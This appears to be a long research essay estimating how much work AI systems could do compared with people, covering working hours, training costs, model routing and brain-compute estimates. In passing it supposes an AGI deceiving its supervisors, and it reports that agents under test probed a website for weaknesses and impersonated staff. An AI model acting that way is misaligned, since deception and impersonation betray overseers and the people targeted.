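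The IMF's figures count unpaid farm work but leave out unpaid cooking, cleaning and care for children or elderly relatives. If everyone aged 15 and over did two hours of such work a day, the human total would rise from 7.6 trillion hours to about 12 trillion, and 10 billion AGIs would work only 7 times as many. An AGI would need a body for most of this unpaid work and for much paid work, such as harvesting or laying bricks. A comparison limited to cognitive work would therefore count fewer human hours and give a larger multiple.

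*Global Working Hours*, which covers 160 countries, finds that people aged 15 to 19 and those over 60 work less in richer countries, mainly because more of the young are in school and more of the old have public pensions. Yet hours per adult vary little with a country's wealth, partly because women work more in richer countries. An AI doesn't attend school or retire, which would matter more in a rich country, but its advantage in total hours would be about the same in rich and poor countries.

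Sleep accounts for a little under half of the extra hours in the factor of 4.2. *Gender differences in time use across age groups*, which uses time diaries from ten industrialised countries, finds that men sleep between 473 minutes a day in South Korea and 524 in Spain. At 500 minutes a day, a person sleeps for about 3,000 hours a year. A worker who could work instead of sleeping would work about 5,100 hours a year, 2.4 times as many as now. The remaining extra hours come from giving up meals, travel, housework and leisure.

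Some of that time contributes to people's work. Sleep helps them remember what they learned during the day, and a researcher may solve a problem on a walk that surveys don't count as work. An AI that matched only what a person produced at a desk would fall short of the person's output for the week, and the factor of 4.2 would overstate its advantage.

### How much training each instance needs

A professional who starts school at 6, begins work at 23 and retires at 65 spends 17 years in education and 42 at work. Those 42 years include about 88,000 working hours. An AGI running continuously would work that many hours in 10 years.

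A developer trains a model once for all its instances. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest training run known at the time of the estimate. An instance that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the common guess for the brain, could run for a very long time on that much computation:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 16,000 years

If a million instances each ran for a year, training would equal 1.6% of the computation they used, or about six days of running time each. With 10,000 instances, it would equal 1.6 years each. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models. Divided among 33 million instances, the same training would equal about four hours each.

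These small numbers depend on the model running on far more chips than the developer used to train it. Suppose a developer trains a model on all its chips for four months and then runs it on the same chips. Each instance's share of the training is four months of running time, however many chips the developer owns, because doubling the chips would double both the number of instances and the computation put into training. If the developer replaced the model after a year of use, training would have taken 4 months out of 16, or 25% of the chips' time, compared with 29% for the professional, whose education takes 17 years out of 59.

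Growth in the number of chips makes this comparison more favorable to AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. A training run that took four months on all of the 2024 capacity would take 27 days on all of the 2025 capacity. But developers also keep making their training runs larger, by about fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI.

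### Why developers keep spending more on training

Developers could keep training cheap by making a modest model and running it everywhere. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* explains why they have a reason to do the opposite. It models an AI system's output as

output = k × I × T^c

where I is the computation spent on running the model, T is the computation spent on training it, and k and c are constants. Twice as much running computation supports twice as many copies, which produce twice as much. More training makes every copy more efficient, and c measures by how much. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of computation quadruples output.

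A developer who doubles the spending on a training run improves every copy of the model. But a country with twice as many children needs twice as many school places, so the extra spending doesn't make any one child better educated.

The gain has a limit, because producing a word takes some minimum amount of computation however well the developer has trained the model. In practice, extra training can replace computation used to run the model only over a range of perhaps a few factors of ten.

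Erdil uses the same trade-off in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* to argue that developers should use similar amounts of computation for training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times as much training would cut the inference needed for the same results tenfold. The developer could then use 10 units for each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. Another tenfold increase in training, with another tenfold cut in inference, would bring the total back to 101.

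The best split between training and inference depends on how much inference extra training saves. If ten times as much training cuts inference a hundredfold, the developer should spend two thirds of the total on training. Training a smaller model on more data, a common method, cuts inference at most about fivefold for 16 times as much training. At that rate, Erdil's formula puts 37% of the total into training. Training should get less than a tenth of the total only if ten times as much training saves less than about a quarter of the inference. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't support a saving that small.

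He also makes a rough check by comparing the compute used to generate tokens with the compute used in training. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day when he wrote, or 36 trillion a year. A typical leading model had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training, so one training run was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens.

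Erdil's argument fails if developers run out of ways to reduce inference compute through extra training. If billions of AGIs were then running, inference compute could far exceed training compute, and the share of AI "in education" would become very small. Developers may also misjudge demand, and one that expected few customers would train too little if many arrived.

### How developers divide their computing power

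Epoch AI has estimated how several companies divide their spending on computation, and Anthropic's IPO filing provides newer figures. The table combines both with estimates from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users | Share spent on serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
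| OpenAI, 2025 | Not given | Not given | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | At most 34% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies with far fewer customers than the other two. The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less reliable than the filing.

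Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), wrote that inference had been taking a growing share of AI companies' computing power, and thought it was already close to half or higher. He said companies resist this because using most of their computing power to serve customers would mean admitting that better models were no longer worth the investment. Anthropic's figures fit his explanation better than his estimate. Its revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, yet the share of its computing bill spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. The company says customers wanted more than it could supply, so weak demand doesn't explain the low share.

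About 43% of all people have jobs, which is the inverse of the factor of 2.3. If half of all AI computing power went to serving users, AI would have only a slight advantage over people in this respect:

50% ÷ 43% ≈ 1.2

At 34%, AI would do worse than people. If all the world's chips could run 10 billion AGIs, but half of those chips are used for development, a forecaster should expect the AGIs to work about 6 times as many hours as humanity instead of 12.

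This may be too harsh, because much of what AI companies call research and development is work rather than education. When a human engineer tests a new algorithm, those hours count as employment. AI companies' spending on experiments should count the same way, as should the computing power Anthropic uses to run Claude for its own staff. The closest equivalent to education is the final training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI finds that such runs account for a small share of research and development spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

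Epoch AI estimates, for example, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a total cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is about a sixth of what OpenAI spent on computation in 2024. This small share also weakens the case that OpenAI's even split between inference and other computation in 2025 confirms Erdil's argument, because he was comparing inference with training, and most of the other half went on experiments.

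The share of AI "in education" could be a sixth or less if only final training runs count as education, or well over half if all development counts. The broader definition suits forecasts of how much AI labour is available to the rest of the economy, and the narrower one suits forecasts of all the work AI does, including research on AI.

If AGIs mainly do AI research, even the narrow figure overstates how many can run at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company in 2027 will use only 5 to 10% of its computing power to run its AI researchers, with 35% going to their experiments and 20% to generating artificial training data.

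Davidson's example avoids much of this problem. It assumes that the developer uses only a tenth of its chips to run AGIs after training, leaving the rest for other work, including developing the next model. Halving his figure of 100 million AGIs to allow for development would therefore count the chips used for development twice.

### Learning on the job

People keep learning after they leave school. A new lawyer learns how a particular judge runs a courtroom, and an accountant learns which of a client's figures usually need checking. People pick up most of this while doing useful work, so it counts as work rather than schooling in the human account.

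A language model can use the text in its context window, but its parameters normally stay the same however long it works, so it starts each session with the same abilities it had in the last one. Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training, would remove this limit. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argued that its absence was the main reason companies got so little use out of AI. A person is often of little use in the first few months of a job and becomes valuable by building up context and learning from mistakes.

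Patel compared this with teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once, and after the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play without ever having practised. No student is likely to learn the instrument this way, however good the notes become.

Patel's objection reduces the value of the AI's extra hours more than their number. Suppose a person and an AI start a job with the same output per hour, and the person's output per hour doubles over the first year while the AI's stays the same. At the end of the year, the AI would be working 4.2 times as many hours as the person but producing only 2.1 times as much.

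The main substitutes are written notes and frequent retraining. An AI agent can save instructions for its later sessions, and when something went wrong in the Bun translation, Sumner changed the instances' instructions. Written notes work well for a rule such as "don't use this command", but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as judging when a client is about to lose patience. Retraining can teach such skills, but the developer needs suitable data and has to decide which lessons are good enough to give to every copy. Retraining may also take months, and an employer may not want competitors to get what its AI has learned.

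In his 2026 essay, Patel still describes training as a one-time cost of learning skills, which a company spreads over all its users. He contrasts this with human workers, who each have to learn from scratch. The two essays are consistent, because spreading the cost works best for skills that all users need, such as programming in a common language, and does little for knowledge that only one office can use.

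Continual learning might also make AI more expensive to run. Operators save a lot of money by batching, which means processing many users' requests together, but all the users in a batch must share the same parameters. If every employer's copy developed its own parameters, the chips would have to read a different model for each, and most of that saving would disappear. Operators could keep most of it by sharing one main model and giving each employer a small set of additional parameters, but a small set may not be able to hold everything an experienced employee knows.

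If developers solve these problems, AI would gain an advantage that people lack. Patel pointed out in 2025 that copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they had learned. A thousand human lawyers who each work for a year gain a thousand separate years of experience, but a model could combine the lessons of a thousand copies and pass them to every copy.

### How long models last

AI developers withdraw models after much less time than a human career lasts. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to software developers for only about four and a half months, from February to July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training run took 90 to 165 days, so it may have lasted as long as that service.

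Retiring a model does not reduce the working time available from AI, because the operator can give its chips to the successor the same day. Retired people, by contrast, still count towards the world's population. When an experienced engineer retires, the employer may need months to find and train a replacement. A company that uses AI can switch to the new model by changing a setting, although it may have to test its instructions again because the new model responds differently.

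Training costs more per hour of work when a model is in use for a shorter time. If a developer trains each model for four months on the same number of chips that will later run it, training takes 25% of the chips' time when a model stays in use for a year, but 40% when it stays in use for six months. A developer would accept the higher share if the new model were enough of an improvement. People face a similar choice when they go back to university mid-career, but they also lose their salary while they study.

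### Idle time and interruptions

An AI agent is idle while it waits for a person, just as an employee is. If an agent stops at 6 p.m. each day to ask a question and its supervisor replies at 9 a.m. the next morning, it works only 9 hours in 24, not much longer than a person does.

While one agent waits, its operator can use the same chips for other customers, or for training when few customers are active. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around its busiest hours to reduce costs (*AI's compute wars*, 2026). An operator with many customers and a queue of training jobs can get close to 168 hours of work a week from its chips, even if no single agent works that long. Some capacity is still wasted, because research jobs tend to keep chips less busy than final training runs do.

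AI systems lose very little time to hardware failures. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The system still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. At the same failure rate per GPU, an instance running on 32 GPUs would be interrupted about once every two months, and the operator could restart it on other chips.

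Software faults and safety problems can be more serious because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If a developer discovered that its AGI was deceiving its supervisors, the developer might have to stop all the copies until it understood the cause. A two-week stoppage would remove only 4% of the year's working hours, but all the copies' work would stop at the same time. Human staff fall ill or make mistakes at different times, so an employer rarely loses all of them at once.

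The risk may also lead operators to run agents only when someone is available to monitor them. In October 2026, agents that another organisation was testing probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they accessed no private data.

### The longest unattended runs

AI agents don't tire, but their work can get worse over a long session. Everything an agent reads and writes adds to the text it has to process, and models tend to overlook details as that text grows. When the text approaches the model's limit, the software usually replaces it with a summary and continues from there. This resembles Sotala's idea of replacing a tired digital mind with a rested copy, and in both cases any information that isn't passed on is lost.

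Long runs therefore often consist of many short sessions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes one of the longest well-documented examples. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A simple program started a new session whenever one ended. If all 16 instances ran throughout, the average session lasted less than three hours.

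The resulting compiler had about 100,000 lines, could build the core of the Linux operating system, and cost just under $20,000. Carlini mostly left the instances alone, but he put a lot of effort into the tests they used to check their code. Towards the end, their fixes and new features often broke parts of the compiler that had worked before.

The Bun translation is similar evidence, except that Sumner monitored it for most of its 11 days. Both projects were by employees of the company that sells the model, and both had unusually good automatic tests. An instance that runs for two weeks without a break works 336 hours, about as many as a person with a 43-hour week works in eight weeks. Most employers would expect a new employee to keep track of a job's purpose for considerably longer than eight weeks.

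## Using smaller models for easier tasks

The last advantage in Davidson's footnote is that AI can use smaller models for easier tasks, while a person uses the same brain to add up a restaurant bill as to prove a theorem.

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of the brain's energy use and concluded that goal-directed thinking raises its glucose consumption by only about 5% above rest. The brain runs on about 17 watts, so concentrating adds less than one watt. People therefore save little energy by thinking less hard, whereas an AI system can save energy by using a smaller model. The studies relied on scans of glucose use and blood flow because measuring the brain's fuel directly is highly invasive, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025).

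Making a task harder seems to add little to the brain's energy use. In one experiment that Jamadar and colleagues describe, the link between glucose use and communication among brain regions changed most when people began an easy task, and only slightly more when the task became harder. Researchers still disagree about whether mental effort uses extra energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* reports that some think it uses none beyond the brain's normal needs, while many scans show increases in particular regions. On either view, the brain's total energy use hardly changes.

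People save on easy tasks by finishing them sooner. AI is claimed to offer a further saving, because a small model also uses less computation for each word it produces.

### Organisations already sort work by difficulty

One reply is that AI should be compared with organisations, since organisations don't give every task to their best people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) uses an economic model in which less knowledgeable workers try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to experts. It quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions".

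Suppose a firm has 100 hours of work. Junior staff do 70 hours at $25, experienced staff do 25 hours at $50, and an expert does 5 hours at $200. The average is $40 an hour, a fifth of the expert's rate. But the firm still uses 100 hours of human thinking, and a junior's brain needs as much energy as an expert's. The reply is therefore stronger when a forecaster compares the cost of AI with wages, which already reflect this division of labour, than when they compare numbers of minds.

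AI operators can also change their mix of small and large models much faster than firms can change their mix of junior and senior staff. If a law firm gets only difficult cases one month, its junior staff can't become partners in time to help, whereas an AI operator can replace a small model with a large one on some of its chips within minutes. Ide and Talamàs don't estimate what this flexibility is worth, because all the AI agents in their model have the same level of knowledge.

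### How much routing can save

The saving from routing compares two average costs:

saving = cost per task with the large model ÷ average cost per task after routing

Suppose a developer has three models, which cost 1, 5 and 25 units per task. The small model can do 70% of tasks, the medium model another 25%, and only the large model can do the remaining 5%:

0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 25 = 3.2

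Using only the large model would cost 25 per task, so routing cuts the cost by a factor of 7.8. The table shows how quickly this saving shrinks under less favourable assumptions.

| Situation | Average cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The large model does everything | 25 | 1 |
| The router sends every task to the cheapest model that can do it | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| As above, but the small model fails 10% of its tasks and the large model redoes them | 4.95 | About 5 |
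| 30% of tasks need the large model and all the others are free | 7.5 | 3.3 |

The last row is an upper limit. If 30% of the work needs the large model, the saving can't exceed a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, however cheap the small models become. Amdahl's law limits the benefit of faster thinking in the same way.

The example also assumes that all tasks are equally long. If the hardest 5% of tasks each need ten times as many words as the others, the large model handles much more of the work and the saving falls from a factor of 7.8 to 2.5.

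The costs of 1, 5 and 25 are proportional to OpenAI's launch prices for the GPT-5 family in August 2025, when a million output tokens cost 40 cents with GPT-5 nano, $2 with GPT-5 mini and $10 with the full model. Anthropic's range was narrower in late 2025, from $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, so even a customer with only easy tasks could cut costs by at most a factor of five.

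The gap is far wider across the whole market. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the cost of 1,000 questions at less than half a cent with the cheapest model they compared and $200 with OpenAI's o1-pro, about 45,000 times as much. Few customers would have used o1-pro for everything, so the ratio is a poor guide to what they could save.

### Ways to spend less on easy work

Developers can get a usable small model through distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger model. The large model answers many questions, and the developer trains the small one to give the same answers or to assign the same probabilities to each possible next token. If a task takes 25 units of compute with the large model and 1 with the small one, a distillation run that takes 24 million units breaks even after a million tasks. The small model usually learns only part of what the large one can do,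 so distillation works best for tasks that recur often, such as sorting customer complaints.

The operator then has to decide which model gets each task. A router makes this choice before any model starts work. RouteLLM, an early router from 2024, was trained on data about which answers people preferred, and chose between a strong model and a weak one. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut costs by up to half.

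A cascade chooses after seeing an attempt. FrugalGPT, another early system, began with a small model and moved on to larger ones if the answer didn't seem good enough. With two models, the average cost is:

cost of the small model + share of tasks passed on × cost of the large model

A cascade tries each task on a small model first and passes it to a large model if the small one fails. If the small model costs 1 unit per task, the large model costs 25, and 30% of tasks are passed on, the average cost is 8.5 units, about 2.9 times less than using the large model for every task. Even if the small model failed 90% of the time, the average would be 23.5 units, a small saving. This works only if the operator can recognise bad answers cheaply, and hard tasks take longer because the small model tries them first.

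Draft models, which guess the next few tokens for a large model to check, save time but not computation. The large model still has to process every token, including the guesses it rejects. In the earlier example, it checked five guesses for every 3.4 tokens it gained, on average, so it did about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as it would have alone. On a busy server that is short of arithmetic capacity, the method saves little or nothing.

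Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. But the usual designs use the same number of parameters for easy and hard tokens, so the computation per token is about as fixed as the brain's. Brains also leave most of their capacity unused at any given time. Quanta Magazine reports that neurons fire about 4 times a second on average, although they would transmit the most information at about 250. Mixture-of-experts models make AI cheaper to run, but they don't give it the advantage Davidson describes.

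Operators can also adjust how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' figures imply that GPT-6 Astra writes at most 130 tokens before answering on its lowest setting, less than a hundredth as many as on its highest. This saves many tokens on easy questions, but people also adjust their effort, answering some questions immediately and thinking about others for a week. A forecaster who counts adjustable reasoning as an AI advantage should first subtract what people save by finishing easy tasks quickly.

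Choosing the model and the amount of reasoning together may work better than choosing the model alone. *R2-Router* (2026) calculates that a perfect router could reach a quality score of up to 0.98 if it chose the length of the answer as well as the model. A perfect router that could choose only the model scored 0.90, but on a different set of questions, which may explain some of the difference.

### What routers save in tests

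To estimate the most that routing could save, Fowler and colleagues gave 21 models ten attempts at each question in 16 benchmarks. A hypothetical perfect router, given each model's chance of answering each question correctly, could match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost on average.

| Benchmark | Cost with the best single model (cents) | Cost with a perfect router (cents) | Saving |
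|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.54 | 0.02 | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (long computer tasks) | 260.84 | 25.39 | 10 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 1.04 | 0.41 | 2.6 |
| LiveBench coding, with an agent | 3.34 | 1.37 | 2.4 |

Such estimates are easy to inflate. When 21 models each make only a few attempts at a question, a cheap model may look reliable by luck. Fowler and colleagues, who work at Martian, a company that sells routers, corrected for this and found that failing to do so distorted cost estimates by up to 88%. Their saving comes partly from switching between companies, since one company's cheap model may be better value than another's expensive one. A single developer choosing among its own model sizes would probably save less.

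Real routers do much worse. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested routers on 13 leading models and 10 sets of questions. The best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, at 31.7% lower cost. Several others couldn't match GPT-5's accuracy at any price. The early systems FrugalGPT and HybridLLM struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial service OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models that the researchers couldn't control.

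The savings of 1.5 and 6.8 come from different models and questions, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much better routers could become. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a test of 20 small models of similar size that scored only accuracy. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores as 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect router.

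Routers seem to recognise a question's subject better than its difficulty. Always using the best model for each set of questions would have scored 73.1, only slightly more than the best router. When three or fewer of the 20 models could answer a question, two of the leading routers got it right less than a quarter of the time. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* cites a study of 21 routers that found a similar weakness. In that study, a simple method that looks up the most similar past questions did about as well as more elaborate ones.

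A task's difficulty is hard to judge in advance because the wording often doesn't show it. "Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes?" is short and uses only school mathematics, but nobody has proved the answer. A request to reformat a 50-page contract looks demanding but may be routine. Experienced managers also misjudge difficulty when they assign work, but they can usually ask a colleague how the work is going.

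A forecaster who needs a figure for existing routers could reasonably use 1.5, with 6.8 as an optimistic upper limit. More capable models may be better at judging which tasks they can do, which would bring the two numbers closer together.

### ChatGPT's automatic router

The largest public trial of routing began in ChatGPT with GPT-5's release in August 2025, and it increased the use of expensive models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

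The formula for the saving assumes that people would otherwise use the large model for everything. Most ChatGPT users had only been using the quick default, so for them the router could only add to the cost. If an answer with reasoning costs ten times as much as a quick one, increasing the share of answers with reasoning from 1% to 7% raises the average cost by about half.

In December 2025, OpenAI turned off the router that automatically switched models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default instead, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A source told The Decoder that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Lu and colleagues found GPT-5's router more accurate than its competitors but much more expensive, since it could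 choose only from OpenAI's own models.

These figures are weak evidence that customers prefer small models. The Decoder notes that even people who chose a model themselves often couldn't tell which one suited their question. A company that pays for each token has a much stronger reason to choose carefully than someone with a free account.

### When a small model needs more computation

A small model can cost more than a large one if the task is too hard for it, because it may succeed only after a very long chain of reasoning or many attempts. At GPT-5's launch prices, GPT-5 nano would cost more than the full model on any task where it needed more than 25 times as many tokens.

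*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, includes this trade-off. Each task has a threshold, which is the amount of training a model needs to do the task with the least possible computation. For a model with less training than the threshold:

computation for the task = minimum for the task × (threshold ÷ the model's training)^m

GATE estimates that m is between 1 and 2. A model with a tenth of the necessary training would therefore need 10 to 100 times as much computation for the task. If the minimum is 25 units, the undertrained model would need between 250 and 2,500. Like the earlier trade-off between training and running a model, this one works only over a limited range. Beyond that, the small model can't do the task at all.

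This is a strong argument against using small models for hard tasks, but Davidson's claim is about easy tasks, where a small model may already be above the threshold. GATE acknowledges that small models may then be cheaper, but leaves this out of its calculations and expects the effect to be "very modest".

They can expect this partly because easy tasks already take little computation in GATE. In its equations, the minimum computation rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and the largest model can do any task below its threshold for that minimum. GATE therefore assumes that a large model can do easy work with almost as little computation as a small one. Adjustable reasoning makes this partly true, since a large model can answer an easy question in a few words. But each of those words still takes more computation than a small model's would, and GATE includes no estimate of the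 total difference.

### Delegating parts of a long job

An AGI working on a month-long project could use small models for the easy steps. Most professional work contains such steps, so this might save more than choosing one model for each whole project. Fowler and colleagues used one model throughout each long task and note that they may therefore have underestimated the saving.

Suppose a large model that uses 25 units of computation per token needs one fact from a 50,000-token error log. If it read the whole log, it would use 1.25 million units. A small model that uses 1 unit per token could read the log and write a 200-token summary using 50,200 units, and the large model could then read the summary using another 5,000. Delegating the reading would reduce the computation for this step by a factor of about 23.

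Delegation saves much less when the small model needs all the context the large model has. The small model can't use the large model's stored intermediate results, so it has to process the whole project history itself. With a 100,000-token history and a step that needs only 500 tokens of writing, the small model would use about 100,500 units, while the large model, which has already processed the history, would use 12,500. Human managers face the same problem when explaining a task would take longer than doing it.

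### Mistakes that nobody notices

The cost of a failed task in the routing example was 25 units, because the large model redid it. If nobody notices the failure, the customer pays for its consequences instead. Routing a task to the small model is then worthwhile only if:

money saved per task > extra chance of an unnoticed error × average cost of such an error

Suppose the large model costs 25 cents per task and the small one costs 1 cent, and the small model makes unnoticed errors on an extra 2% of tasks. Saving 24 cents is worthwhile only if the average error costs less than $12. An error that takes up 15 minutes of an employee's time at $50 an hour would exceed that limit. Even a free small model would raise the limit only to $12.50.

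People may also check a small model's work too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which workers who overestimate an AI's ability put too little effort into each project, and the combined result can get worse as the AI improves. Routing could encourage this mistake if customers judge the service by its best model and don't know that a smaller one wrote the answer.

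Small models are most useful where errors do little harm or a computer can detect them. If a small model writes a function that fails its tests, the operator loses a few cents and tries a larger model. But if it overlooks a drug interaction in a patient's record, the error may go unnoticed until the patient becomes ill.

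## Counting AI systems in human workers

Forecasters convert computing power into workers in two main ways. The brain method divides the FLOP/s of the available AI chips by an estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s. The token method divides the number of tokens the chips produce in a day by the number a model needs to do a day of human work. For OpenAI's chips in 2025, the brain method gives about 100,000 brains and the token method gives about 7 million workers.

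### How much computation the brain does

The usual figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. One of his methods is to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Carlsmith assumed that each synapse receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal.

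lowest estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

highest estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

He compared this range with the results of other methods, such as scaling up from programs that imitate the retina and calculating a physical upper limit from the brain's energy use. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

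These estimates assume that someone has written the right software, which Carlsmith warned might be very hard. An inefficient AGI could need far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It is also possible that an AGI could need far less, just as a pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with a tiny fraction of the computation a person's brain uses.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* used the central estimate to work out what AI labour might cost. It put the rental price of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1 an hour and its speed at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten would match the brain for $10 an hour. An H100 at the $2 an hour that Erdil assumed would reduce this to about $1, if it reached its advertised 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Davidson's figure for the A100 was only about a third of its advertised speed, and the same fraction for the H100 would give $3 an hour. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain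 would put that $3 anywhere between 3 cents and $300.

Demand for AI chips may already be pushing prices back up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

### How many brains the world's chips could match

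Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By its figures, total sales reached about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that this total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026.

31 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 6.2 × 10²² FLOP/s

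| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Brains that all the chips could match |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 62 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 620,000 |
| 10²¹ | 62 |

The uncertainty about the brain is much larger than that about chip sales, which Epoch AI usually estimates to within a factor of about 1.5.

Even the central figure of 62 million is too high in practice, because chips that run language models spend much of their time moving data. At the 5 to 30% of peak speed that Epoch AI has assumed for OpenAI's chips, the estimate falls to between 3 and 19 million. Some of the chips sold by mid-2026 had also not yet been installed. Of those running at the end of 2025, the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran other kinds of AI, such as the programs that choose posts for social media feeds.

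Running 10 billion AGIs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take at least 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 160 times the mid-2026 total. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in a little over five years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown at a similar rate since 2024, 2.5-fold a year. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the largest buyers have been increasing their spending by about 70% annually. If total spending grew at that rate for five more years, it would reach $14 trillion a year, around an eighth of current world output. Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies' computing power can keep growing at its current pace for long without dramatic changes in the economy.

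FLOP/s also doesn't capture improvements in memory, which matter a lot for running AI agents. Li therefore built an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each simulated request has 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new ones (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). On this measure, the capacity of the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for peak operations. The index estimates theoretical capacity. When Epoch AI checked it against one model, Kimi K3, running on Nvidia's GB300 chips, the real throughput was about half the calculated value.

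### How many workdays the tokens could cover

Chan and colleagues used the token method in September 2026 to estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run if its systems reached expert level:

researchers = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million

The estimate of 20 million tokens per researcher-day might be too low or too high by a factor of ten, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

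Their approach follows Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla published in October 2025. They estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways:

- From its chips. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day at realistic speeds. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
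- From its customers. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens for software developers, this comes to 20 trillion.

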